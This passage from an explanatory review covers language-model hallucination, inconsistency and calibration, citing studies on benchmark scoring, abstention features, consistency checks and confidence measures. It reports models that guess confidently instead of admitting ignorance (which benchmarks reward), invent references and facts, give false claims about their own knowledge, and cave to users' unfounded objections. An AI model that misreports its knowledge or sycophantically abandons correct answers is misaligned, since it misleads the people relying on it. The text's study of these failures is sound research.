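Some of the assumptions are unrealistic, since real training text contains errors and people's questions do not follow the same distribution as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the assumptions fail, but that is their judgment and not part of the theorem. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

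Some hallucinations have causes other than one-off facts. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Other errors come from how a model represents text. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found the single D by spelling the word out. Models process tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters, which makes counting letters harder.

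### Why models need not hallucinate

The theorems apply to every model, but they imply errors only when a model's $\delta$ is small. $\delta$ is typically small after pretraining, but chat training can change that. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

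OpenAI makes the same point with a small model that has learned no Māori. It can simply decline a question in that language, while a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. Recognizing its limits can therefore be easier for a model that has learned less. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is evidence that a large commercial model can also decline most of the questions it would get wrong.

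### How scoring rewards a guess

Chat training could reward models for declining, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If the test also deducts a point for an error, the guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. In general, a guess with a probability $c$ of being right and a penalty of $L$ for being wrong has an expected score of

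$$c - (1-c)L,$$

which is above zero only when $c$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 30% guess | Chance of being right above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, even guessing a birthday at random is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if a test gives full credit to at least one answer and none to abstentions, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

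Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how penalizing errors can change which model ranks higher. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost none. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a one-point penalty for each error, it would score about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5.

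The team examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so a made-up answer may still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

The calculation is certain, but its effect on real models is an inference. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods, which plausibly favors models that guess. However, Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Argon's low rate also means that developers can resist the incentive. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, often gave wrong answers on AA-Omniscience despite the instruction to admit ignorance. That is what one would expect if training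 had made guessing a habit, though it does not show that benchmark scores were the reason. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses.

### How recognizing a name can trigger an answer

Other researchers have looked for the point inside a model that determines whether it answers or declines. They study its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing the next token. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to recognizable concepts. Researchers can test whether a feature affects the reply by strengthening or weakening it while the model runs.

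In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that make the model decline to answer are active by default. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names, which suppress this default and let the model answer. A question about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, doesn't suppress the default, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

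The same thing can happen without intervention when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These are case studies of single prompts, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

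Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found similar features in Google's small Gemma 2 models, using a larger set of examples (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature responded to known items such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to unfamiliar ones such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

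The team tested the second feature by asking the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the feature for known items had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The team had found the features in the pretrained model, so chat training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

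In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found the same pattern in newer models by comparing questions about real and invented names. For example, they paired "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the same question about the nonexistent *Starlight Reverie*. The difference between the model's average activations for the two kinds of question gives a direction in activation space. In Qwen3-4B, adding this direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it made it abstain less.

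The direction overlapped slightly with the one for refusing harmful requests. In one example, Qwen3-4B was unsure who played a fictional film character. When the researchers subtracted the harmful-request direction, it confidently named an actress who does not exist. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore also make it less likely to admit ignorance, though Itai and colleagues studied only two small models and did not test such training.

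Features for familiar names could also cause the pattern that Fan and colleagues saw with invented and obscure items, but nobody has yet traced the features in those models.

### Signals that arrive too late

A model can also answer despite having evidence that it should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of each reply, they took the raw score of the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that begins an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

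The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had detected the problem. But they still favored answering 27% of these questions on average, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. In one example the difference was 3.25, which makes the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining token at temperature 1.

Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers made an answer more likely, and later ones made it less likely, but often too weakly to change the outcome. A small program that used these components' activity chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than a method based on the models' own scores. The models therefore contained useful information that their replies did not reflect.

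No one could have answered the questions in this study, for instance because the passage left out the necessary fact. The study shows that a warning signal can fail to affect the reply, but not how often this happens when a question has an answer that the model never learned.

### From false facts to false claims about oneself

Pretraining text contains even less information about what a model knows than about the birthdays of obscure people. Many people write about what they know, but they are describing themselves. Nobody can describe what a new model knows before it is trained, and descriptions of older models may not apply to it. When a pretrained model generates an answer to "Do you know this term?", it probably relies on how people answer such questions.

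A different kind of self-report offers some support for this. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and working out its last digit in parallel. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums.

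However, the 20% result doesn't apply directly to self-assessment. The theorem assumes that answers follow no pattern, but a model is more likely to know common terms than rare ones, so it could learn a useful rule without any information about itself. The theorem also assumes error-free training text, but "I know this term" can be true of the person who wrote it and false of the model that repeats it.

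The general bound does not help either. A yes-or-no question has one valid answer and one error, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1, the judge rejects both answers, and the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at least zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, which shows that with two options the error rate is at least the lowest misjudgment rate any model of the same type could achieve. Nobody can calculate that rate in advance for self-assessments, so researchers have to measure how well models distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

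The scoring argument is stronger in one respect when a tester just counts the terms a model claims to know. Every "yes" then earns a point, whether or not it is true, while a guess on an ordinary test earns a point only if it is right. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a count would produce one that always says yes. There is no evidence that developers do this, and the incentive cannot explain GPT-5's false denials of knowing economic figures. Chat training that rewards caution might explain those denials, but this is also an inference.

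The evidence most relevant to self-assessment comes from inside models. Even when a model doesn't know a fact, such as someone's birthday, its activations may contain the information needed to answer "Do you know this?" To test whether Gemma 2 uses this information, Ferrando and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song. The model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown items. Strengthening the internal feature associated with known items pushed it slightly further toward "yes", while strengthening the one associated with unknown items made it less inclined to say it knew familiar items.

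This experiment shows that signals of familiarity influence whether a model claims to know something, and that the claim can be wrong. The researchers caution that these signals may be specific to recalling facts and may not indicate other kinds of self-knowledge. For example, a model may recognize the name of a programming task without being able to complete it. Some self-reports do more than echo human text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can sometimes notice and name a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations.

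## What inconsistency is and how it is measured

A language model is inconsistent when it gives different answers to questions that should get the same answer. A single false answer can be a hallucination, but a tester can detect inconsistency only by comparing two or more answers, which doesn't require an answer key. If a model replies that it knows a term and an hour later replies that it doesn't, at least one reply is false, even if the tester doesn't know which.

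### Kinds of inconsistency

The simplest kind of inconsistency is when a model gives different answers to the same question. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that describes a man called Rodrigo as a footballer for Manchester City, then for Atlético Madrid, and then as a Costa Rican actor and musician. The question stayed the same, so the differences come from sampling.

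A change of wording can also change the answer. In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "no" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" but "yes" when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one. The two questions mean the same thing, and 3691 is prime. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions, lowered the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. The paper attributes much of the loss to the models' familiarity with the published wording. If so, the original scores overstated what the models knew.

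A model's answer may also depend on the order of the options. It may agree with a statement when "agree" is the first option and disagree when it is the last. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models with personality questionnaires. The scores changed when the researchers switched to an equivalent prompt or reordered the options, and for ChatGPT the change was statistically significant in 29 of 30 comparisons. Personality questions have no answer key, so the researchers had no grounds for preferring one version of the questionnaire to another.

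Those models are old, and later results are mixed. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests applied to language models, reports that some advanced models had stable personality scores across settings. It also cites several studies in which small changes of wording, syntax or option order shifted the answers systematically. A systematic shift goes in the same direction each time, so a tester who repeats only one version of the question will not notice it.

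A model may also change its answer because a user objects. Suppose it correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user replies, "Are you sure? I think it's Sydney", and the model agrees. Chern and colleagues used this kind of challenge in their benchmark. The challenge should contain no new evidence, since a model should correct a mistake when given a good argument.

A model can also be inconsistent between producing an answer and judging it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for an example of a concept and some of the example's true attributes. It chose the six-yard line in a soccer stadium and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When they showed the model its own answer, it judged that the line did not have all of these attributes. Similarly, a model may accept an invented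 term as real but reply that it doesn't know what the term means.

Finally, answers can change from one day to another. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. For the first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Whether an answer was correct could depend on the day, but Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Many of the other answers were accurate throughout. The 22 questions are enough to show that such changes happen, but too few to show how common they are in general.

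A change in a model's answer between dates has more possible causes than a change between two runs a minute apart. The developer may have updated the model, the chatbot may have found a different web page, or the right answer may have changed, in which case the model should change its answer too. Full Fact found chatbots that presented old figures or policies as current, and a chatbot that did this every day would be consistent even though its answers were out of date.

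### Agreement between answers

The most direct measure of consistency is the agreement rate, the share of pairs of answers that match. The model in the earlier example answers "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether it knows a word. Two runs will both give "yes" 49% of the time and both give "no" 9% of the time, so the agreement rate is 58%.

If the same probabilities apply to all 100 of the tester's technical terms, she will count about 70 yeses on Monday and about 70 on Tuesday. But the answers will differ between the two days on about 42 of the terms, which she can only discover by comparing them term by term.

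Some agreement is luck, and tests with few possible answers produce more of it. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this with the formula

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p},$$

where $C$ is the observed agreement rate and $p$ is the rate expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative score means less than chance. They set $p$ at one half for a test with two possible answers. At that setting, the agreement of 58% becomes 0.16.

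Even 0.16 is too high for this example. Two unrelated lists that are each 70% "yes" will agree on about 58% of the terms, so the model's answers about particular terms are no more consistent than chance. Cohen's kappa has the same form but calculates $p$ from how often each reply occurs, and it gives zero here. The difference matters whenever a model favors one reply, as many favor "yes".

### Right once or right every time

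When there is an answer key, testers can measure accuracy and consistency together. The older measure, pass@k, is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in $k$ tries. The stricter measure, pass^k, is the share that it gets right every time. If the model has the same probability $p$ of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

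A model that is right 97% of the time has a 0.97⁴ = 0.885 probability of being right four times in a row. It will therefore give at least one wrong answer in four tries on more than one question in nine.

| Chance of being right on one try | Right at least once in 4 tries | Right 4 times out of 4 | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | about 0.002% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 41% | 3% |
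| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61% |

The right measure depends on whether anyone checks the answers. A programmer who can run each attempt against tests needs only one working attempt, so pass@k describes the model's usefulness fairly well. Someone who acts on every answer without checking needs all of them to be right, so the appropriate measure is pass^k.

A model is usually more accurate on some questions than others, and this affects pass@k and pass^k differently. If one model has a 97% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and another always gets the same 97 right and the other three wrong, both average 97% accuracy. The first has a pass^4 of 88.5% and a pass@4 of nearly 100%. The second scores 97% on both, because its result on each question never changes. A low pass^4 alone doesn't prove that a model is inconsistent, since it may be wrong every time on the same questions.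 The gap between pass@k and pass^k is better evidence of inconsistency.

Testers can run more than $k$ tries. With six answers to a question, they can calculate the share of the 15 possible sets of four in which every answer is right. If one of the six is wrong, ten of the 15 sets include it, so the estimate of pass^4 for that question is one third.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark built around the stricter measure. It contains 544 prompts that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

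The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. Some variations are not paraphrases, so the right answers within a family may differ. A family tests whether a model can apply the same simple skill each time, which is broader than testing whether it repeats an answer.

The main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of the four prompts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The team tested 18 models and sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. They also calculated family pass@4, which gives credit for solving a family at least once.

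The top five models got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single try, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%. Outside the top five, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

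These results are better than independent errors would produce. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If each answer had carried the same 2.2% risk of error, the model would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of families. It did so for 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a small number of families.

Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions in a way that makes failures more common. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions where a failure would look absurd for a model that could solve hard problems. The failure rate on a random selection of easy questions would therefore probably be lower.

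The results also don't show that people are more consistent. Four people answered each original question, and the team kept the question only if at least three were right. Faisal gives their average accuracy as 90.8%, which is below the single-try accuracy of the best models. Each person answered a question only once, so the figure doesn't show whether one person would be right 16 times in a row.

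Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) included an image. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. The headline scores are therefore a poor guide to how consistently a model will answer a text-only question such as "Do you know this term?"

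### Semantic entropy

Agreement is easy to count when the answers are "yes" or "no" or multiple-choice letters, but harder to count in free text, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. A participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues noted that a low probability for a word may reflect only a choice of phrasing, such as "footballer" instead of "football player".

In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues proposed a measure called semantic entropy, which ignores such differences. The tester first samples several answers to the same question. A second program then sorts them into groups with the same meaning, usually by checking whether each answer implies the other. If $p_m$ is the share of answers in group $m$, the semantic entropy is

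$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m.$$

Suppose a tester asks five times which club Rodrigo plays for, and gets these answers:

| Answer | Group |
|---|---|
| "Man City" | Manchester City |
| "He plays for Manchester City." | Manchester City |
| "Manchester City" | Manchester City |
| "Atlético Madrid" | Atlético Madrid |
| "Real Madrid" | Real Madrid |

The groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first contributes 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44, and the other two contribute 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46 each, so the entropy is about 1.37 bits. It would have been zero if all five answers had meant the same thing, and 2.32 bits if they had all meant different things. Comparing only the exact text would also have given 2.32 bits, because all five answers are worded differently.

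The original method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The simpler version above works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available, but it is less precise, since an answer that a model gives 10% of the time will be missing from 59% of sets of five samples. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. "Rodrigo is a footballer" and "Rodrigo plays for Manchester City" are compatible, but only the second implies the first. A program that groups answers only when each implies the other will therefore separate them and overstate the disagreement.

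### Using consistency to find hallucinations

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. The variation is a clue that the model didn't know. A model that has learned a fact should give most of its probability to one answer, so repeated samples should agree, whereas a model that is guessing will spread its probability over many answers. This suggests that hallucinations can be detected by comparing repeated answers, without looking anything up.

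SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the idea to each sentence of a long answer. The program samples more answers to the same prompt and checks whether they support the sentence. One version turns the content into multiple-choice questions and compares the answers. Cheng and colleagues built a similar check into RELIC, an interactive program that splits an answer into claims and shows the user which other samples support or contradict each one.

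People also use this method informally. Before building the program, the RELIC team watched five volunteers look for facts in a language model's output. All of them generated several answers to compare, but never more than five per question. One was inclined to trust the model if the first three answers agreed.

That rule works much better for questions with many possible answers than for yes-or-no questions. Three random guesses at a birthday will almost never match, so agreement would be strong evidence that the model had learned a date. But if a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, three answers will all agree one time in four, and five will all agree one time in 16. Most questions in a self-assessment evaluation are yes-or-no questions, so a few matching replies are weak evidence that the model has any stable basis for its claim.

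### Steadily wrong, or varying around a right answer

Taking more samples doesn't help detect an error if the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT, "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" Pi is about 3.14, so the answer is yes, but ChatGPT repeatedly answered no. A method that checks only for disagreement would have classified all of these answers as true.

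The opposite failure happened with a question about whether any US senator from a particular state had attended a particular college. ChatGPT answered correctly at temperature zero but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so a consistency check would have flagged the correct answer as a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement between samples is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, although the two are correlated.

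Their own method, SAC3, adds two comparisons. It has a model reword the question in several ways without changing its meaning, and it also puts the original and reworded questions to a second model. A language model then judges whether each new answer means the same as the first one. It has to compare each question and answer as a pair, because rewording a question can reverse the answer. For example, "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides one and itself?"

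Each comparison scores 0 if the meaning is the same and 1 if it differs. The method averages the scores within each type of comparison and adds the averages. In the 3691 example, the first answer was that the number is not prime because it is divisible by 7 and 13. Asking again produced the same verdict each time, though one reply gave the divisors as 7 and 19. Simple resampling therefore gave a score of 0, which indicates no problem. All three rewordings produced the opposite verdict, for an average of 1. The second model also contradicted the first answer on both the original question and the rewordings, which adds 2. The total is 3, the highest possible score.

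Zhang and colleagues measured how well this score separates false answers from true ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 50%. SAC3 reached 99.4% and 97.0% on two sets of yes-or-no questions. On two sets with free-text answers, it reached 88.0% and 77.2%, which was 13.8 and 6.7 points better than resampling alone.

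The scores for yes-or-no questions are less impressive than they look. One of the two sets asks only about prime numbers, so the right answer is always "yes", and a program that flagged every "no" would have got a perfect score without checking any arithmetic. The free-text results are better evidence, and they show that many hallucinations went undetected. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes, so a second model is also less independent than it seems.

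Only part of the method works for claims a model makes about itself. A tester can reword "Do you know this term?" and see whether the reply changes, as it often did in the Spanish dictionary study. But she can't check the reply by asking a second model the same question, because the second model would answer about its own knowledge, and the two models could give opposite answers and both be right.

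### Producing an answer and judging it

Developers often have a model check its own work, for example by reviewing a program it has just written. The check is hard to interpret if the model applies a different standard the second time. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested for this in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 3,951 trials covering 491 concepts. They define a concept as a reusable rule, category or principle, such as Bayes' rule or myocardial infarction.

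In each trial, the model was asked to write text with a specified property, and the same model then judged whether the text had that property. There were 12 tests of three types. In the first type, the model altered a multiple-choice question and then answered it. In the second, it wrote a sound or deliberately flawed explanation and then evaluated it. In the third, it listed examples and attributes of a concept and then checked them.

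The models were much more consistent on some tests than on others. When they gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it, their average score, corrected for chance, was 0.89. When they listed several true examples, it was 0.60. In another test, the models rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solved the new question. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 on this, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is indistinguishable from chance at that sample size.

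These failures were mostly not random. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the trials five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the most common result. But we can't tell from the scores which step went wrong. GPT-5.2 may have written a faulty question, in which one of the old options was still right, and then correctly chosen that option. Because the test works without an answer key, this case gets the same score as a sound question followed by a wrong answer.

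Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated known medical mistakes from a physician-checked collection. Surprisingly, the more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a standard medical knowledge exam. An increase of 0.1 in the consistency score went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models but may get more error-prone ones.

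The evidence for a general dilemma is weak. The relationship comes from a comparison of only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict how many mistakes the model made on that concept, so a tester could not use consistency to find the answers most likely to be wrong. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

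The association became substantially weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which a model gives a right answer with an incomplete explanation and then decides whether to endorse it. Such explanations closely resemble one of the common medical mistakes in the collection, advice that is broadly right but omits a safety warning or a reason to seek urgent care. The models that scored as more consistent may therefore simply have been more tolerant of incomplete answers.

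Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their measure does not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. On tests where approval counts as agreement, a model that approves everything it has written will look consistent, much as Mistral-7B looked knowledgeable when it said yes to every Spanish word.

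## Whether models know what they know and can do

A consistent claim can still be false, so researchers also compare models' claims about themselves with the results of a graded test. They usually ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no, because a percentage can be more or less wrong. A model that fails after giving itself a 60% chance of success is less wrong than one that fails after giving itself 99%.

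### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. A model can do either without the other.

Let $p_i$ be the stated confidence on item $i$, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model gets the item right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let $N$ be the number of items. The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the items into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more items:

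$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\right|.$$

The result depends on the bins. If a tester puts everything in one wide bin, overconfidence on some items cancels underconfidence on others.

The Brier score needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, its expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term disappears only when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term remains even when $p = q$, and it is smallest when $q is near 0 or 1. Comparing two models' Brier scores therefore mixes calibration with accuracy.

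Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, which was also used to measure how well SAC3 separates true answers from false ones. Here, AUROC is the probability that the model stated higher confidence on a randomly chosen item it got right than on a randomly chosen item it got wrong, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. AUROC depends only on the order of the stated confidences, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

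### A worked example with ten terms

Suppose a model rates its confidence that it can define each of ten technical terms, and a graded test then shows that it can define three.

| Stated confidence | Graded result |
|---|---|
| 99% | right |
| 97% | right |
| 95% | wrong |
| 93% | right |
| 90% | wrong |
| 88% | wrong |
| 85% | wrong |
| 83% | wrong |
| 81% | wrong |
| 80% | wrong |

Five of the ten terms have a confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence is 94.8%, and the model got 60% of them right, a gap of 34.8 points. The other five average 83.4%, and the model got none right, a gap of 83.4 points. Each bin holds half the terms, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 59.1 points or 0.59. The Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as stating 50% every time.

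Yet ranking the terms by confidence separates right from wrong almost perfectly. Pairing each term the model got right with each one it got wrong gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and the right term has the higher confidence in 20 of them. In the exception, the right term has 93% and the wrong one 95%. The AUROC is therefore 20/21, or about 0.95.

A model that can define the same three terms but states 30% confidence for all ten has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, both much better than the overconfident model's. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Its confidence scores would not help a tester find the three terms, whereas the overconfident model's scores would place all three in the top four.

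A self-assessment evaluation reports a total, so it depends on calibration. If the tester counts every term with a confidence above 50%, the overconfident model scores ten out of ten despite its excellent AUROC. The tester could correct the total by grading a sample of terms and finding that, for this model, 93% or more means "probably" and anything lower means "no". This is called recalibration, and it requires an answer key for the sample.

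### P(True) and P(IK)

The most favorable evidence for self-assessment is still a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues. They mainly studied pretrained models without chat training, ranging from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest model gave to the letters were close to how often those options were right. Larger models were generally better calibrated. But the results depended heavily on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply because the model chose that option too rarely.

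To obtain P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question, its answer and two lettered options, "True" and "False". P(True) is the probability the model gave to the "True" option, which the researchers read from the model's calculations instead of asking the model to state it. Without worked examples in the prompt, most values lay near 50% and were poorly calibrated, but calibration became reasonably good with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, and let it use agreement between them as evidence. In one prompt, the five answers for the third US president were Jefferson twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. Seeing several answers helped less when the answers were long, as with computer programs.

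Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers concluded that models were improving faster at checking answers than at producing them.

P(IK) is the model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia set and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model, separate from its text, and trained the model to give this probability through it. On trivia questions it had not seen, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

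The model's estimate that it knew the answer, P(IK), also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding an article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. On math problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading hints did, though misleading hints also raised it.

P(IK) did much worse on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. The table compares the largest model after training on trivia alone with the same model after training on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and programming. Neither version was trained on the school math problems.

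| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School math problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its probabilities were far off. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was more than four times as high as after training on all four tasks. On the word-prediction task it gave low probabilities to nearly everything and scored 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Most of its errors on new tasks came from understating what it could do. Training on all four tasks helped, but the model then became overconfident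 on the school math problems.

Suppose the tester from the earlier examples wanted P(IK) scores for her 100 technical terms. A model trained on trivia might rank the terms usefully, but she could not trust the sum of its scores as an estimate of how many terms it knows. To get a reliable total, she would need to grade its answers to questions on similar terms.

### From probabilities to spoken confidence

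Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models after RLHF and found that their probabilities were badly calibrated, since this training pushes a model toward whatever reply earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that setting turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. Testers can't apply this fix to commercial models whose probabilities aren't available, so most later studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number in its reply. Researchers call this number verbal or verbalized confidence.

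Stated confidence differs from P(True) in that the model generates it as text, like the rest of its reply. *Not One Belief* (2026) recounts that GPT-3 could express calibrated confidence in words after special training, but that chat models without it often overstate their confidence. In the paper's own experiments with conversations, P(True) still ranked correct answers well. Stated confidence changed mainly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the number of turns instead of the evidence. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration further.

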